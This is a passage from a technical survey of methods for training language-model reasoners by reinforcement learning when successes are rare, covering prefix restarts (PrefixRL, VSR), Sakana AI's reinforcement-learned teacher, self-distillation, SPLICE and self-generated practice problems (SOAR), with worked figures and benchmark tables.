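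Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. It completes all ten about once in 170,000 attempts, so nearly every group of eight fails. If it receives the first nine steps, it succeeds 30% of the time, and 94% of groups contain both a success and a failure. If training then raises its accuracy on the last step to 95% and the starting point moves back one step, the success rate is 0.3 × 0.95, or 28.5%. Even in the final stage, when the model has practised nine steps and must write all ten, its success rate starts at 0.3 × 0.95⁹, or 19%. Each stage adds only one unpractised step, so training time grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps instead of exponentially.

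Moving the starting point in stages worked only slightly better than ordinary reinforcement learning. Accuracy dropped when a new stage began, and Xi and colleagues suspect the model had overfitted to the short, easy endings. R3 therefore mixes all the starting points, usually five or six per solution, throughout training. With Llama2-7B, it scored an average of 4.1 points higher than ordinary reinforcement learning across eight reasoning tasks. Every run began with supervised fine-tuning, so these experiments did not test a model that never succeeds.

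### From old attempts to a training set

In their main experiments, Setlur and colleagues sampled the starting model until an attempt passed the check, a method called rejection sampling. The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they had first fine-tuned on long reasoning. They chose 1,000 problems from the DAPO collection and Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. The model had failed each problem 512 times, but further sampling eventually produced a success on every one, so its true success rates were very low but not zero.

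They cut each successful attempt at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length. The training set combined the resulting 3,000 prefixed problems with the 1,000 originals, and the prefixes stayed the same throughout training. The position of the cut matters. On five problems they examined closely, the model almost always failed until the prefix reached a key idea, such as a useful lemma, and then its success rate jumped.

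The prefix serves only as input. Training masks its tokens and changes the probabilities of the tokens that the model has just written. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) explains that without the mask, the prefix tokens would receive the advantage of the new continuation, so a good prefix could become less likely because the continuation failed. If a whole group shares one prefix, these effects on the prefix cancel in the simplest update, because the advantages sum to zero. They don't cancel if the software weights attempts by length, as the original GRPO does.

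The same paper also restarts coding agents. Restoring the text alone isn't enough for these agents, so the paper reruns the saved actions in the real environment to rebuild the files and tool outputs the agent had at that point.

### What the theorems guarantee

Setlur and colleagues prove that practice on prefixed problems doesn't change the original goal if every stored attempt is correct and the model can represent a policy that writes exactly those attempts with probability 1. That policy earns full reward on every problem, with and without a prefix. The highest possible total reward is therefore full reward on every problem, so any policy that reaches it must also solve all the original problems.

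This result covers only the end point. A model that is far from perfect may gain more reward by improving on the prefixed problems than on the originals. The assumption also fails in the earlier example of a shortcut that works only with a hint, because no policy there solves the problem reliably without the hint.

A second theorem bounds how far the trained policy's success rate falls short of the best possible one. Up to constant factors, the shortfall is at most

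√(KL(μ ‖ π₀) / T) + √(log(T|F| / δ) / N)

with probability 1 − δ. T is the number of updates and N the number of continuations sampled for each. KL(μ ‖ π₀) measures how much the policy μ, which writes the stored attempts, differs from the starting model π₀. F is a finite set of functions from which the algorithm chooses its estimate of the chance of success at each point. The theorem assumes that F contains the right function for every policy.

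If the stored attempts came from the starting model, with at most R tries per problem, the paper estimates that the KL term is of order log R, and log R is only about 14 for a million tries. This estimate takes μ to be the starting model restricted to its correct responses. The theorem instead assumes that μ always produces one stored text. The KL term is then minus the log-probability of that text under the starting model, and it grows with the text's length. This makes the bound looser, though still not exponential in length.

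The algorithm in the proof also differs somewhat from the one in the experiments. The proof's version fits an explicit estimate of future success and keeps drawing new prefixes of all lengths, while the experiments used plain policy gradient with three fixed prefixes per problem.

To show how much a stored success can help, the paper constructs a task with a hidden string of H binary choices and a reward only for getting the whole string right. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs about 2^H attempts, or a billion for H = 30. A learner that starts from prefixes of the correct string can learn the last choice, then the one before it, and so on, so the number of attempts it needs doesn't grow exponentially with H. But this learner must already have the string, and finding it by chance would also take about a billion attempts.

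### How the benefit reaches problems without a prefix

Setlur and colleagues also trained models on prefixed problems alone and tested them with prefixes of every length. Success rose first near the lengths used in training, then at shorter ones, and finally with no prefix at all, an effect they call back-generalization. When training used only very long prefixes, the effect was slower but measurable after 800 steps.

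One explanation, which overlaps with POPE's, is that the model learns to finish from certain intermediate points and sometimes reaches similar points unaided. This alone would not change how unaided solutions begin. To see whether the beginnings changed, the researchers trained on prefixes of a single solution to each of two hard problems and counted keywords that indicated a strategy. When keywords became more or less common in the continuations of prefixes, they did the same in the early part of unaided solutions, although the model was never trained on those early positions. This is probably because both kinds of response depend on the same parameters.

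The model could learn a different strategy from the one in the prefix. On one problem, the Erdős–Gallai theorem, a result about networks, appeared in more than half of the prefixes and initially in about 90% of the model's continuations. The share of continuations mentioning it fell steadily during training, while an approach using a theorem of Dirichlet, which had appeared in under 2% of responses, became more common. The same shift occurred in solutions the model wrote without a prefix.

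Another experiment trained the model on a problem about a sports league's schedule, with a different problem and its full solution in the prompt. The problem in the prompt was about friendships among 300 people, and both problems reduce to counting connections in a network. After training, the model's pass@4 was 63% on the league problem and 60% on the friendship problem, which it had never practised. Training on the league problem alone gave 18% on that problem and little transfer. Putting an unrelated geometry problem in the prompt instead didn't help.

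This training barely raised the probability of the solution in the prompt, so the model hadn't memorised its wording. The model might still have learned the final number, which was in the prompt throughout and is all the checker examines. The results on new problems are better evidence that the model improved in general.

### Why old text works better as a prompt than as a target

Supervised fine-tuning on the stored successes raised pass@1 after reinforcement learning, but pass@64 began to fall after about 100 steps. Fine-tuning had sharply reduced the model's entropy, which later dropped as low as 0.01. With so little variety left, reinforcement learning mostly made the model repeat solutions it could already produce.

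Another option is to include the old attempts in reinforcement learning and correct for the fact that a different model wrote them. The correction is the ratio of the attempt's probability under the current model to its probability under the model that wrote it, the same kind of ratio that Agrawal and colleagues use for hints. Over a long text, small differences at each token multiply, which makes the exact ratio extremely unstable. Correcting token by token and clipping the result reduces the noise but introduces a bias. In the experiments by Setlur and colleagues, the size of the gradient still spiked with this version, and training collapsed.

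PrefixRL needs no such correction because every token it trains on comes from the current model. Its gradients were larger on average and less noisy than those of either ordinary or corrected training, partly because the continuations are short. The model wrote less than half as many tokens per batch as in ordinary training.

Imitating old attempts can work under other conditions. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) trains a student, starting from the original base model, to imitate all the attempts from an earlier reinforcement learning run, including failures. The student sees the batches in their original order and gets one update per batch. It closely followed the original learning curve without seeing any rewards. Each batch came from a policy only slightly ahead of the student, which may be why this worked better than fine-tuning on a small set of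 improbable successes. The method requires an earlier run in which the model learned.

### Gains in speed and final reward

Setlur and colleagues plotted each method's accuracy on the original training problems against its total computing, which for PrefixRL included the search for the first successes. PrefixRL needed about half as much computing to match the strongest baseline, which was fine-tuning on those successes followed by reinforcement learning. With equal computing, PrefixRL's final accuracy was 45 percentage points higher for Llama, more than three times the baseline's, and 30 points higher for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Ordinary reinforcement learning remained less accurate than PrefixRL even with 64 attempts per problem instead of eight.

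The gains extended to competitions outside the training set. Llama's pass@1 rose from 38.2% to 61.3% on AIME 2025 and from 29.2% to 49.4% on HMMT 2025. The improvement on AIME was even larger at pass@64, so besides becoming more consistent, the model had begun to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

*Max Out GRPO Signal* tests an independent version of PrefixRL that uses the same kind of fixed prefixes but takes them from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. With this method, Qwen3-1.7B scored 36.2% on new problems from the same source as its training set, compared with 30.1% for GRPO and 33.1% for fine-tuning followed by GRPO. This confirms the direction of the original PrefixRL result but not its size, since the model and training budget were also much smaller.

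Successful attempts from another model family can work too. Llama learned about as well from Qwen's prefixes as from its own, and finding them took less compute because Qwen solved the problems more often. Llama's prefixes helped Qwen noticeably less and took more compute to find. When Llama trained only on long Qwen prefixes, transfer to unprefixed problems was still limited after 800 steps, so a wide range of lengths seems more important when the prefixes come from another model family.

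### Choosing where to restart

In the independent test of PrefixRL, the prefixes stayed fixed as the model improved. By the middle of training, most groups had eight successes out of eight, while some still had none, so most of the sampling was wasted. The paper reporting this test also proposes its own method, which keeps adjusting the prefix lengths and scored 48.2% on the new problems. The training budget for that method doesn't include the initial measurements used to set the lengths. The final model also had a pass@1 of about 17%, without a prefix, on problems it had failed 16 times before training, although 16 failures are weak evidence that the model couldn't solve a problem.

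Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Variance-Optimal State Resampling for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derive a rule for choosing restart points. A point s should receive attempts in proportion to

d(s) × √(p(s)(1 − p(s)))

where d(s) is how often the model's own attempts pass through s and p(s) is the chance of success from there. The second factor is the spread of outcomes, which is largest at 50%. This choice minimises the noise in a properly weighted gradient estimate, provided that ∇ log π has the same average squared size at every point and for successes and failures alike.

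Suppose a model finds a key idea once in 500 attempts and then succeeds half the time. Multiplying how often each point is reached by its spread of outcomes gives the start a weight of 1 × 0.032 and the key idea a weight of 0.002 × 0.5, or 0.001. The rule therefore still favours the start by 32 to 1, compared with 500 to 1 in ordinary sampling. The working method, VSR, stores prefixes only from successful attempts. In this example, all of those attempts contain the key idea, so only the spread of outcomes matters, and it favours the key idea by about 16 to 1.

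VSR estimates p(s) without extra sampling. If a fraction p₀ of the original group succeeded, the estimate at a fraction α of the way through a successful attempt is (1 − α)p₀ + α. The estimate reaches 50% at 43% of the way through with one success in eight, at 33% with two, and at the beginning with four. The preferred starting point therefore moves toward the beginning as the model improves, as in a reverse curriculum, but without a schedule.

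On BabyAI, a set of simulated tasks in which an agent follows written instructions, VSR restarted from a store of the model's own successes. With VSR, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model succeeded 47.6% of the time, compared with 30.4% for the method that VSR extends. Choosing restart points at random from the store gave 46.1%, and never refreshing the store gave 36.7%, so most of the gain came from restarting at recent successes. The rule for scoring restart points mattered less, though it also beat random choice on average in a repeat with three runs per method, by 48.2% to 44.0%.

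For hard mathematics, VSR first filled its store with solutions from DeepSeek-R1. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct then averaged 19.1% on six benchmarks, compared with 17.1% for random restarts from a fixed store and 15.4% for GRPO. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved only from 37.2% to 37.6%.

A shorter prefix can be better for training even if it leads to fewer successes. In *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL*, Wang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) train on the prefix as well as the continuation, so a longer prefix gives the model more unfamiliar text to imitate. They measure unfamiliarity by surprisal, the negative log-probability of the text. They score each prefix by multiplying the chance that a new ending succeeds by the surprisal of the part of the solution it replaces. Late in one run, prefixes that left about a quarter of the surprisal to the model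 led to success 44% of the time, and those that left half did so 24% of the time. The second kind still scored higher, 0.099 to 0.080.

They used this method only for groups in which every attempt failed. With it, Qwen3-4B averaged 67.3% pass@12 on five competitions, compared with 64.0% with GRPO. Inserting the whole reference solution into failed groups gave 56.7%, further evidence that a correct solution can be a poor one for the model to imitate.

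### The cost of the first success

A search needs as many attempts to find a first success as ordinary training does. PrefixRL saves attempts after that, because it can restart from the same success for the rest of the run, while ordinary training uses a rare success for an update and then needs another.

Searching for successes also takes less compute per attempt than training does. By the estimate that Setlur and colleagues use, a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations to sample a token and another 6N to train on it, so four search attempts use as much compute as one training attempt of the same length. If each of 1,000 problems takes 2,000 attempts, the search uses as much compute as training on 500,000 attempts, which is more than a run of 400 steps with 1,024 attempts per step. At a success rate of one in a million, the search would use as much compute as about 600 such runs.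 Reusing old attempts saves compute mainly when they already exist from earlier work.

A long search can also collect false successes. Suppose a model solves a problem properly once in 10,000 attempts but guesses the right number once in 1,000. About ten of every eleven stored successes will then be guesses, and their prefixes may not help the model solve the problem. Checking that a prefix raises the success rate would catch many of these false successes, but it would require more sampling.

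If the starting model never succeeds in any practical number of attempts, the first success has to come from another model or a person. The small Qwen model's attempts on the hard star graphs would have produced no successes to cut into prefixes, but the copy trained on smaller graphs could have supplied plenty.

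## Training a teacher that is shown the answer

POPE and PrefixRL start the model closer to the answer, but the model still has to reach it to earn a reward. In June 2025, Cetin and colleagues at the Japanese company Sakana AI removed that requirement. Their Reinforcement-Learned Teacher, or RLT, receives a problem and its solution and has to explain how to get from one to the other. Its reward depends on how much the explanation helps a second model, the student. The student then learns from the explanations by supervised fine-tuning and solves new problems without them.

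Student models taught by a seven-billion-parameter teacher scored slightly higher than those trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. The smaller teacher never had to solve a problem itself, so the method avoids the search for a first success.

### The two parts of the reward

After the teacher writes an explanation, the training system puts it into the student's format. The problem comes first, then the explanation, presented as the student's own reasoning, and then the solution. The system computes the probabilities the student assigns to this text, without sampling anything from the student.

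The first part of the reward measures how probable the solution is once the student has read the explanation:

r_SS = avg[ log π_s(solution tokens) ] + α × min[ log π_s(solution tokens) ]

Here π_s is the student's probability for each token of the solution, given the problem and the explanation. The second part measures how natural the explanation is for someone who has not seen the solution:

r_KL = avg[ KL(π_θ ‖ π_s) ] + α × max[ KL(π_θ ‖ π_s) ]

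At each token of the explanation, KL compares the teacher's distribution over next tokens, π_θ, with the student's. Only the teacher has the solution in view. KL is zero if the two agree, and large if the teacher is confident of a token that the student considers unlikely. The full reward is

r = r_SS − λ × r_KL

with λ = 3 and α = 0.01. The minimum and maximum keep a single bad token from disappearing in the average of a long text.

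One problem in the paper is to find the range of x⁴ + 4x² + 4 when x is at least 0. The answer is [4, ∞). Suppose the teacher writes three explanations, A, B and C. In A, the teacher rewrites the function as (x² + 2)², notes that its smallest value is 4, and adds that it grows without limit. B is just the answer, [4, ∞). C is vague advice about studying how the function behaves.

B makes the solution most probable, because language models readily repeat text they have just been given. But suppose B has eight tokens, and the student, which is given only the problem, assigns the "4" a probability of 2%. If the teacher assigns it a probability of 1, the KL at that token is log(1/0.02), or 3.9, which adds 0.49 to the average over the eight tokens. The table uses invented but plausible values for the rest and leaves out the small α terms.

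| Explanation | Solution's average log-probability | Average KL | Advantage, first part only | Advantage, both parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: derivation | −0.20 | 0.05 | +0.52 | +1.30 |
| B: repeats the answer | −0.05 | 0.49 | +0.88 | −1.13 |
| C: vague advice | −1.00 | 0.02 | −1.40 | −0.17 |

With the first part alone, training would reinforce B most. When Cetin and colleagues set λ to zero, the teacher did indeed learn to copy the solution into its explanation, and its students averaged 34.1% on three benchmarks, below the 39.2% of the model they started from. Removing the minimum and maximum did less harm, and the students scored 47.4% instead of 49.5%. Explanations became much longer and more repetitive, because extra easy tokens dilute a hard step in the average.

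### Why the reward works before anything is solved

Suppose the student gives the full text of a solution a probability of 10⁻⁹ after one explanation and 10⁻⁷ after another. The student's sampled solutions would almost certainly fail in both cases, so a correctness reward would be 0 for each. The log-probabilities differ by 4.6, so they can rank the two explanations. Two explanations almost never get exactly the same score, so nearly every group has non-zero advantages.

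The stored solution also affects the update directly, because changing it would change the score of every explanation. In ordinary GRPO, the solution has no direct effect on the update when every attempt fails.

A non-zero advantage can still be noise, as the exploration bonuses showed. To test whether explanations with higher rewards teach better, Cetin and colleagues had the teacher write sixteen explanations for each problem before its reinforcement learning. They sorted these by reward into sixteen datasets, from best to worst, and trained a separate student on each. The students' scores followed the ranking closely, with a correlation above 0.89. Training on the top-ranked set alone gave about 90% of the improvement that came from training on DeepSeek-R1's traces. Much of the benefit may therefore come from choosing good explanations, which needs no reinforcement learning.

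*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) derives a reward of the same form from probability theory. Let p be the student's chance of reaching the solution unaided, and q the teacher's distribution over explanations z. Then

log p ≥ E[ log π_s(solution | problem, z) ] − KL(q ‖ π_s)

where the average E runs over explanations from the teacher and KL now covers the whole explanation. The two sides are equal when the teacher writes exactly what the student would have written in its own successful attempts. The ideal teacher under this formula therefore supplies the rare successes that the student would otherwise have to wait for.

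If p is one in a million, log p is −13.8, so explanations that make the solution certain must have a total KL of at least 13.8. Spread over 1,000 tokens, that averages only 0.014 per token, so a long explanation can reach an improbable solution through steps that each seem fairly natural. The inequality doesn't apply exactly to the RLT reward, which averages over tokens and uses a weight of 3.

### Results against much larger teachers

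The teacher started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. After a short round of supervised fine-tuning to teach it the new format, it trained with GRPO for 125 steps on problems drawn from a collection of about 17,000 mathematics and programming problems with solutions. Each step used 1,024 explanations, 64 for each of 16 problems, so the run covered only about 2,000 problems.

The trained teacher then explained all 17,000 solutions, and Cetin and colleagues fine-tuned student models on its unedited explanations. The strongest comparison used the same problems with DeepSeek-R1 traces that the company Bespoke Labs had cleaned up with another model. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

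| Student and training data | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, none | 10.0% | 74.2% | 33.3% | 39.2% |
| 7B, 1,000 R1 traces | 13.3% | 80.0% | 33.8% | 42.4% |
| 7B, 1,000 RLT explanations | 20.0% | 80.4% | 41.9% | 47.4% |
| 7B, 17,000 R1 traces | 20.0% | 82.0% | 37.8% | 46.6% |
| 7B, 17,000 RLT explanations | 23.3% | 82.8% | 42.4% | 49.5% |
| 32B, none | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% | 53.2% |
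| 32B, 1,000 R1 traces | 46.7% | 92.6% | 57.5% | 65.6% |
| 32B, 1,000 RLT explanations | 60.0% | 94.0% | 60.1% | 71.4% |
| 32B, 17,000 R1 traces | 63.3% | 93.0% | 58.1% | 71.5% |
| 32B, 17,000 RLT explanations | 66.7% | 93.4% | 59.6% | 73.2% |

AIME 2024 has 30 problems and each student answered each one once, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. With the full dataset, RLT leads on AIME by one problem at both student sizes, which adds 1.1 points to its average. The results with 1,000 examples are stronger evidence, with the larger student leading by four AIME problems. RLT also scored higher in all twelve comparisons in the table, though many of the margins are tiny. But on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the 7B student trained on R1 traces scored 36.1%, compared with 34.6% for RLT.

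Sakana AI's announcement gives the 7B result as 26.3% compared with 18.9%. These figures match the students' relative improvements over the untrained model, not their scores.

The small teacher also benefited from the large one. Its initial fine-tuning used R1 traces, and the student that scored its explanations had already trained on the full R1 dataset. The experiment therefore shows that a small model can improve on material from a larger one, but not that the small model could have done as well without that material.

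### Preparing a model for later reinforcement learning

Developers often fine-tune a model on reasoning traces before they start reinforcement learning, a step known as a cold start. This can raise a low success rate, so more groups contain a success to learn from. DeepSeek-R1's developers repeated both steps, fine-tuning a fresh copy of the starting model on traces written by a model they had trained with reinforcement learning.

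Cetin and colleagues compared several cold starts for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each followed by one pass of GRPO over 1,389 competition problems. The table gives the average over the same three benchmarks.

| Cold start | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2% | 40.8% |
| Traces from a 7B model trained on correctness | – | 38.6% |
| The same traces, rewritten by GPT-4.1 mini | – | 43.9% |
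| R1 traces | 46.6% | 48.3% |
| RLT explanations | 49.5% | 50.5% |

Most of the improvement came from the cold start, and reinforcement learning added only one or two points. RLT's final lead over R1 traces depends on three AIME problems. The model that started from R1 traces did better on the other two benchmarks together, scoring 45.4% on GPQA Diamond compared with 40.9% for RLT.

RLT's lead over the other 7B teacher looks more decisive, at 50.5% to 38.6%. However, the other teacher was not first fine-tuned on R1 traces. Just rewriting that teacher's text raised the result by more than five points, so part of RLT's advantage may be style learned from R1.

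### A new task without a new teacher

Explaining a solution may be a more general skill than finding one. To test this, Cetin and colleagues gave the teacher 16,000 solved Countdown puzzles, a task it had never practised. A student fine-tuned on the teacher's explanations solved more new puzzles than a model trained directly on Countdown by reinforcement learning, which scored 50.8%. A student trained only on the original mathematics and programming problems already scored 49.2%. The model trained directly by reinforcement learning solved almost the same puzzles as a model fine-tuned on R1 traces with no Countdown practice, with an overlap of more than 98.5%.

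Direct training therefore added little on this task, while explained solutions added more. But the teacher saw a solution to every training puzzle, and the model trained by reinforcement learning saw none. The experiment also didn't include a student fine-tuned on the solutions alone, which would have shown how much the explanations contributed.

### Avoiding exploration is not the same as solving it

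RLT replaces the search for a solution with a different task that, like POPE's, requires an existing worked solution. In one example in the paper, the teacher receives a complete write-up with an approach, code and commentary.

The dense reward also trains only the teacher, and the student improves only by imitating the teacher's text. Cetin and colleagues did not measure whether students learned to solve problems they had repeatedly failed, so the benchmark gains are indirect evidence about whether the method helps when the starting success rate is zero.

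A model that can use a solution doesn't necessarily teach well. In a related method called on-policy self-distillation, the student attempts a problem, and a frozen copy of the same model is given both the attempt and the solution. The copy computes probabilities for every next token in the attempt, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the copy's, so even a failed attempt produces an update.

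In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) tested this method on three Qwen3 models. On problems that a model had failed 12 times, the copy succeeded 41% to 64% of the time when shown the solution and at most 3% without it. But when they cut off attempts just after a mistake and asked the copy whether the reasoning so far was correct, it flagged the mistake only 13% to 26% of the time.

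Students often didn't need the solution either. Qwen3 models can reason at length in a separate block before they answer, and a developer can switch this block off. The largest gains came when the copy had the block on and the student had it off. With these settings, copies that saw only the problem produced better students after 100 updates than copies that saw the solution, by 15 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 9 for the 8-billion one. The students were apparently learning to make the reasoning in their short answers more like the reasoning they could already do in the long block.

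Qiu and Agarwal also trained on problems that a student had failed 16 times with the block off. After about sixteen passes over these problems, the students still succeeded in only 3% to 7% of attempts with the block off. The sets were small, so these passes amounted to at most about 30 updates. The same models could solve the problems with the block on, succeeding in 62% to 78% of attempts.

Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, found that showing the teacher the solution lowered the accuracy of all five reasoning models they trained on mathematics. Qwen3-1.7B fell from 37.2% to 30.8% on three competitions. The same model improved to 39.2% with a larger teacher that did not see the solution, but fell to 35.0% when that teacher saw it.

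A teacher that has seen the solution rarely needs words such as "wait" or "maybe", which often begin a correction. Kaur and colleagues found that its probabilities penalised these words where a teacher without the solution favoured them. The students then wrote shorter responses and checked their work less. Models without extensive training in long reasoning were harmed less, and two of them improved slightly on Countdown.

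Other results also suggest that such teachers work backwards from the answer. *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) tested this by swapping in a different answer. A teacher trained with the answer in view reproduced the substitute 59.1% of the time, about 46 percentage points above chance. In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026), student models that saw only the question began to refer to "the given solution".

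The second part of the RLT reward addresses the same weakness by rewarding the teacher for writing what a student who doesn't know the answer would plausibly write. Self-distillation instead trains the student to imitate a teacher who knows the answer. The collapse without this RLT reward term shows that it matters, but no one has tested RLT by swapping the answer.

### Repairing a failed trace

Another way to use a solution is to correct a model's reasoning only where it gets stuck. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues, 2026) introduced SPLICE, which prepares training data using three models. A demonstrator, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, tries to solve a problem. A tutor from Google's Gemini 2.5 family checks the demonstrator's progress against a reference solution. The student, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, learns from the finished traces.

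When the demonstrator's solution fails the check, the tutor finds the last useful paragraph of reasoning and deletes everything after it. It then inserts a hint, rewritten in the demonstrator's style, and the demonstrator continues from there. The mildest hint states the next goal. If the demonstrator makes no progress, later hints reveal more, and the strongest carries out the one step where it is stuck. For the first 200 tokens after a hint, the system blocks words such as "wait" and "but", because the demonstrator otherwise tends to dismiss the hint and return to its earlier reasoning.

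The method produced accepted traces for 2,130 of 2,500 competition problems. The demonstrator needed no help on 768 of those 2,130. Even the strongest hints failed on the remaining 370 problems. Mahdavi and colleagues then trained the same student on different sets of traces and tested it on 90 AIME problems and 45 olympiad proof problems, with 32 attempts at each proof.

| Training traces | Number | AIME 2024–2026 | Mean proof score, out of 7 | Proofs scoring 6 or more, out of 1,440 |
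|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator's own, unedited | 2,500 | 60.6% | 0.97 | 20 |
| Demonstrator's own, correct only | 768 | 59.9% | 1.04 | 29 |
| SPLICE, all accepted | 2,130 | 61.5% | 1.21 | 25 |
| SPLICE, defective traces removed | 2,009 | 64.4% | 1.15 | 41 |

Training on only the demonstrator's own successes gave little or no improvement over training on everything it wrote. The repaired traces therefore helped in a way that filtering could not, although the correct-only set was also much smaller. The number of high-scoring proofs doubled, but they came from six problems instead of five, so at this score level the student mostly became more reliable on problems it could already solve.

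SPLICE helps the demonstrator before reinforcement learning, whereas POPE helps the learner during it. The student never sees a hint in its prompts, but the hints remain in the text it imitates. They make up only about 4% of the training tokens, yet the student later wrote similar hints to itself in 30.5% of its proof attempts.

Mahdavi and colleagues did not follow this training with reinforcement learning, so its value as a cold start is still untested. The method also relies on a tutor that is stronger than both other models, though the tutor writes little of the text.

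### Preparing with the model's own solutions

A model can also generate its own training data before reinforcement learning. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (RRV, Dineen and colleagues, 2026), the researchers prompted Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to solve about 7,100 school arithmetic problems from GSM8K using particular approaches from George Pólya's book *How to Solve It*, such as working backwards or solving a simpler problem first. They sampled 128 solutions for each problem and approach, discarded the wrong ones, and used a second model to pick the one that best followed the approach. They then fine-tuned Llama on the selected solutions, with up to 64 approaches per problem, a step they call mid-training. Finally, they trained it with GRPO on the DAPO collection.

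Variety is useful because a confident model is hard to change. If the model gives one next token a probability of 99%, a policy-gradient update on that token changes its probability by at most about 0.0002 times the learning rate times the advantage. If four tokens each have a probability of 25%, the factor is 0.19. In that case, a failed attempt also shifts probability mainly to the other three tokens, which may begin different approaches.

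The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks after GRPO. Before any training, the model had a pass@1 of 11.1% and a pass@64 of 46.3%.

| Approaches per problem | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| No mid-training | 16.9% | 44.2% |
| 2 | 17.1% | 43.0% |
| 4 | 17.2% | 44.0% |
| 8 | 16.8% | 44.1% |
| 16 | 18.4% | 48.1% |
| 32 | 17.3% | 45.2% |
| 64 | 17.9% | 47.6% |

GRPO alone raised pass@1 but lowered pass@64. Mid-training prevented that loss with sixteen approaches but not with two to eight. RRV and colleagues suspect that sixteen worked best because each GRPO group also contained sixteen attempts, enough to sample most of the approaches. This explanation fits the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with groups of eight, where eight approaches did best on three of four benchmarks.

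Training on sixteen different approaches to each of 463 problems gave scores about 7% higher, in relative terms, than training on the same number of examples made up of one solution to each of 7,408 problems. Mid-training on the model's own solutions also gave a better pass@64 after GRPO than imitating QwQ-32B, a stronger reasoning model.

The solutions had to be correct, however. When RRV and colleagues repeated the experiment with solutions that used the same approaches but reached wrong answers, the models scored lower than models trained with plain GRPO on all six benchmarks.

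Fine-tuning on wrong answers can sometimes help a model. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) trained three small models on Countdown solutions written by the larger Gemma-2-27B-IT. The models' accuracy rose from almost zero to between 34% and 38% after training on correct solutions, and to between 16% and 21% after training only on wrong ones. A stronger model's failed attempt can contain correct steps that the student hasn't learned, whereas a model's own failures mostly repeat what it already does. Chandra and colleagues also measured accuracy right after fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning, so the two results don't contradict each other.

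Requiring correct solutions from the model itself brings back the original limitation, because the model can prepare only on problems it sometimes solves. This is why the preparation problems came from school arithmetic. Any benefit on harder problems has to come from habits that carry over. The gains in pass@64 suggest that some do, but RRV and colleagues did not separately test problems on which every earlier attempt had failed.

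## Practice problems written by the model itself

In the mid-training experiments, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote its own solutions to school arithmetic problems that people had written. *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from MIT, Meta FAIR and New York University, had the same model write the problems too. In its method, SOAR (Self-Optimization via Asymmetric RL), one copy of the model, the teacher, writes practice problems for another copy, the student. The teacher earns a reward when the student improves on a set of hard competition problems, which the teacher never sees.

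The model had failed each hard problem 128 times. After training on 128 to 256 self-written problems and half of the hard problems from the MATH dataset, the trained models solved 18.9% of the other half within 32 attempts. Training on the hard problems alone gave 9.6%.

### Two nested training loops

In the outer loop, the teacher always receives the same prompt. It contains a list of seven topics, such as algebra and geometry, and an instruction to write one original problem that takes at least two or three steps, together with its answer. The system discards badly formatted responses but doesn't check whether a problem makes sense or its answer is right. It then divides the problems into four sets of 64.

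In the inner loop, a student trains on one practice set for ten steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, with eight problems per step and 32 attempts at each. A match with the teacher's answer earns 120 points, and a wrong answer in the right format earns 10 or 20. The student then answers 64 problems from the hard training set, always choosing the most probable next token. The teacher's reward for the practice set is the student's accuracy on these problems minus its accuracy before the ten steps. Short runs are noisy, so four students train separately on each set and the system averages their results.

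Every problem in a set receives the set's reward. The teacher's update uses RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), a method similar to GRPO in which a set's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the other sets. The students then return to their earlier state for the next round.

If the average reward over three rounds exceeds 0.01, the system promotes one of the students trained on the best set to be the new starting point and stores that set. Later rewards measure improvement over the promoted student, so the teacher has to find problems that still help a better student. No run had more than four promotions.

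### One round with invented numbers

Suppose the student starts with no correct answers on the 64 hard problems. The scores below are invented.

| Practice set | Hard problems solved by each of four students | Teacher's reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.4% | −1.0 points |
| B | 2, 1, 3, 2 | 3.1% | +2.6 points |
| C | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0% | −1.6 points |
| D | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1.2% | 0 |

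The update makes all 64 problems in B more likely, including any useless ones. Over many rounds, useless problems should turn up in good and bad sets about equally often, so their accidental rewards and penalties tend to cancel.

The average reward is 1.2%. If the two previous rounds went equally well, the system would store B and promote one of the two students that scored 2, the median for that set.

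### Where the teacher's first reward comes from

The student's updates come from practice problems on which some of its attempts match the teacher's answer and others don't. These updates also change how the student handles hard problems. The teacher earns a reward if the updates turn even one of the 64 wrong answers into a right one.

If no student solves any hard problem, all four sets earn 0 and the teacher has nothing to learn from. The teacher's training then fails for the same reason as ordinary GRPO. SOAR therefore works only if students can solve some of the hard problems after a short period of practice.

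The experiments met this condition, because the true success rates were not zero. When Sundaram and colleagues sampled the starting model again on the MATH problems in the test half, its pass@1 was 0.3% and its pass@32 was 7.5%. They explain these nonzero rates on their project page with a Bayesian calculation. If all success rates were equally likely beforehand, a problem that the model failed on all 128 attempts would have about a 72% chance of a pass@32 of at least 8%. The average pass@32 under that assumption would be 20%, so the problems were harder than the assumption implies.

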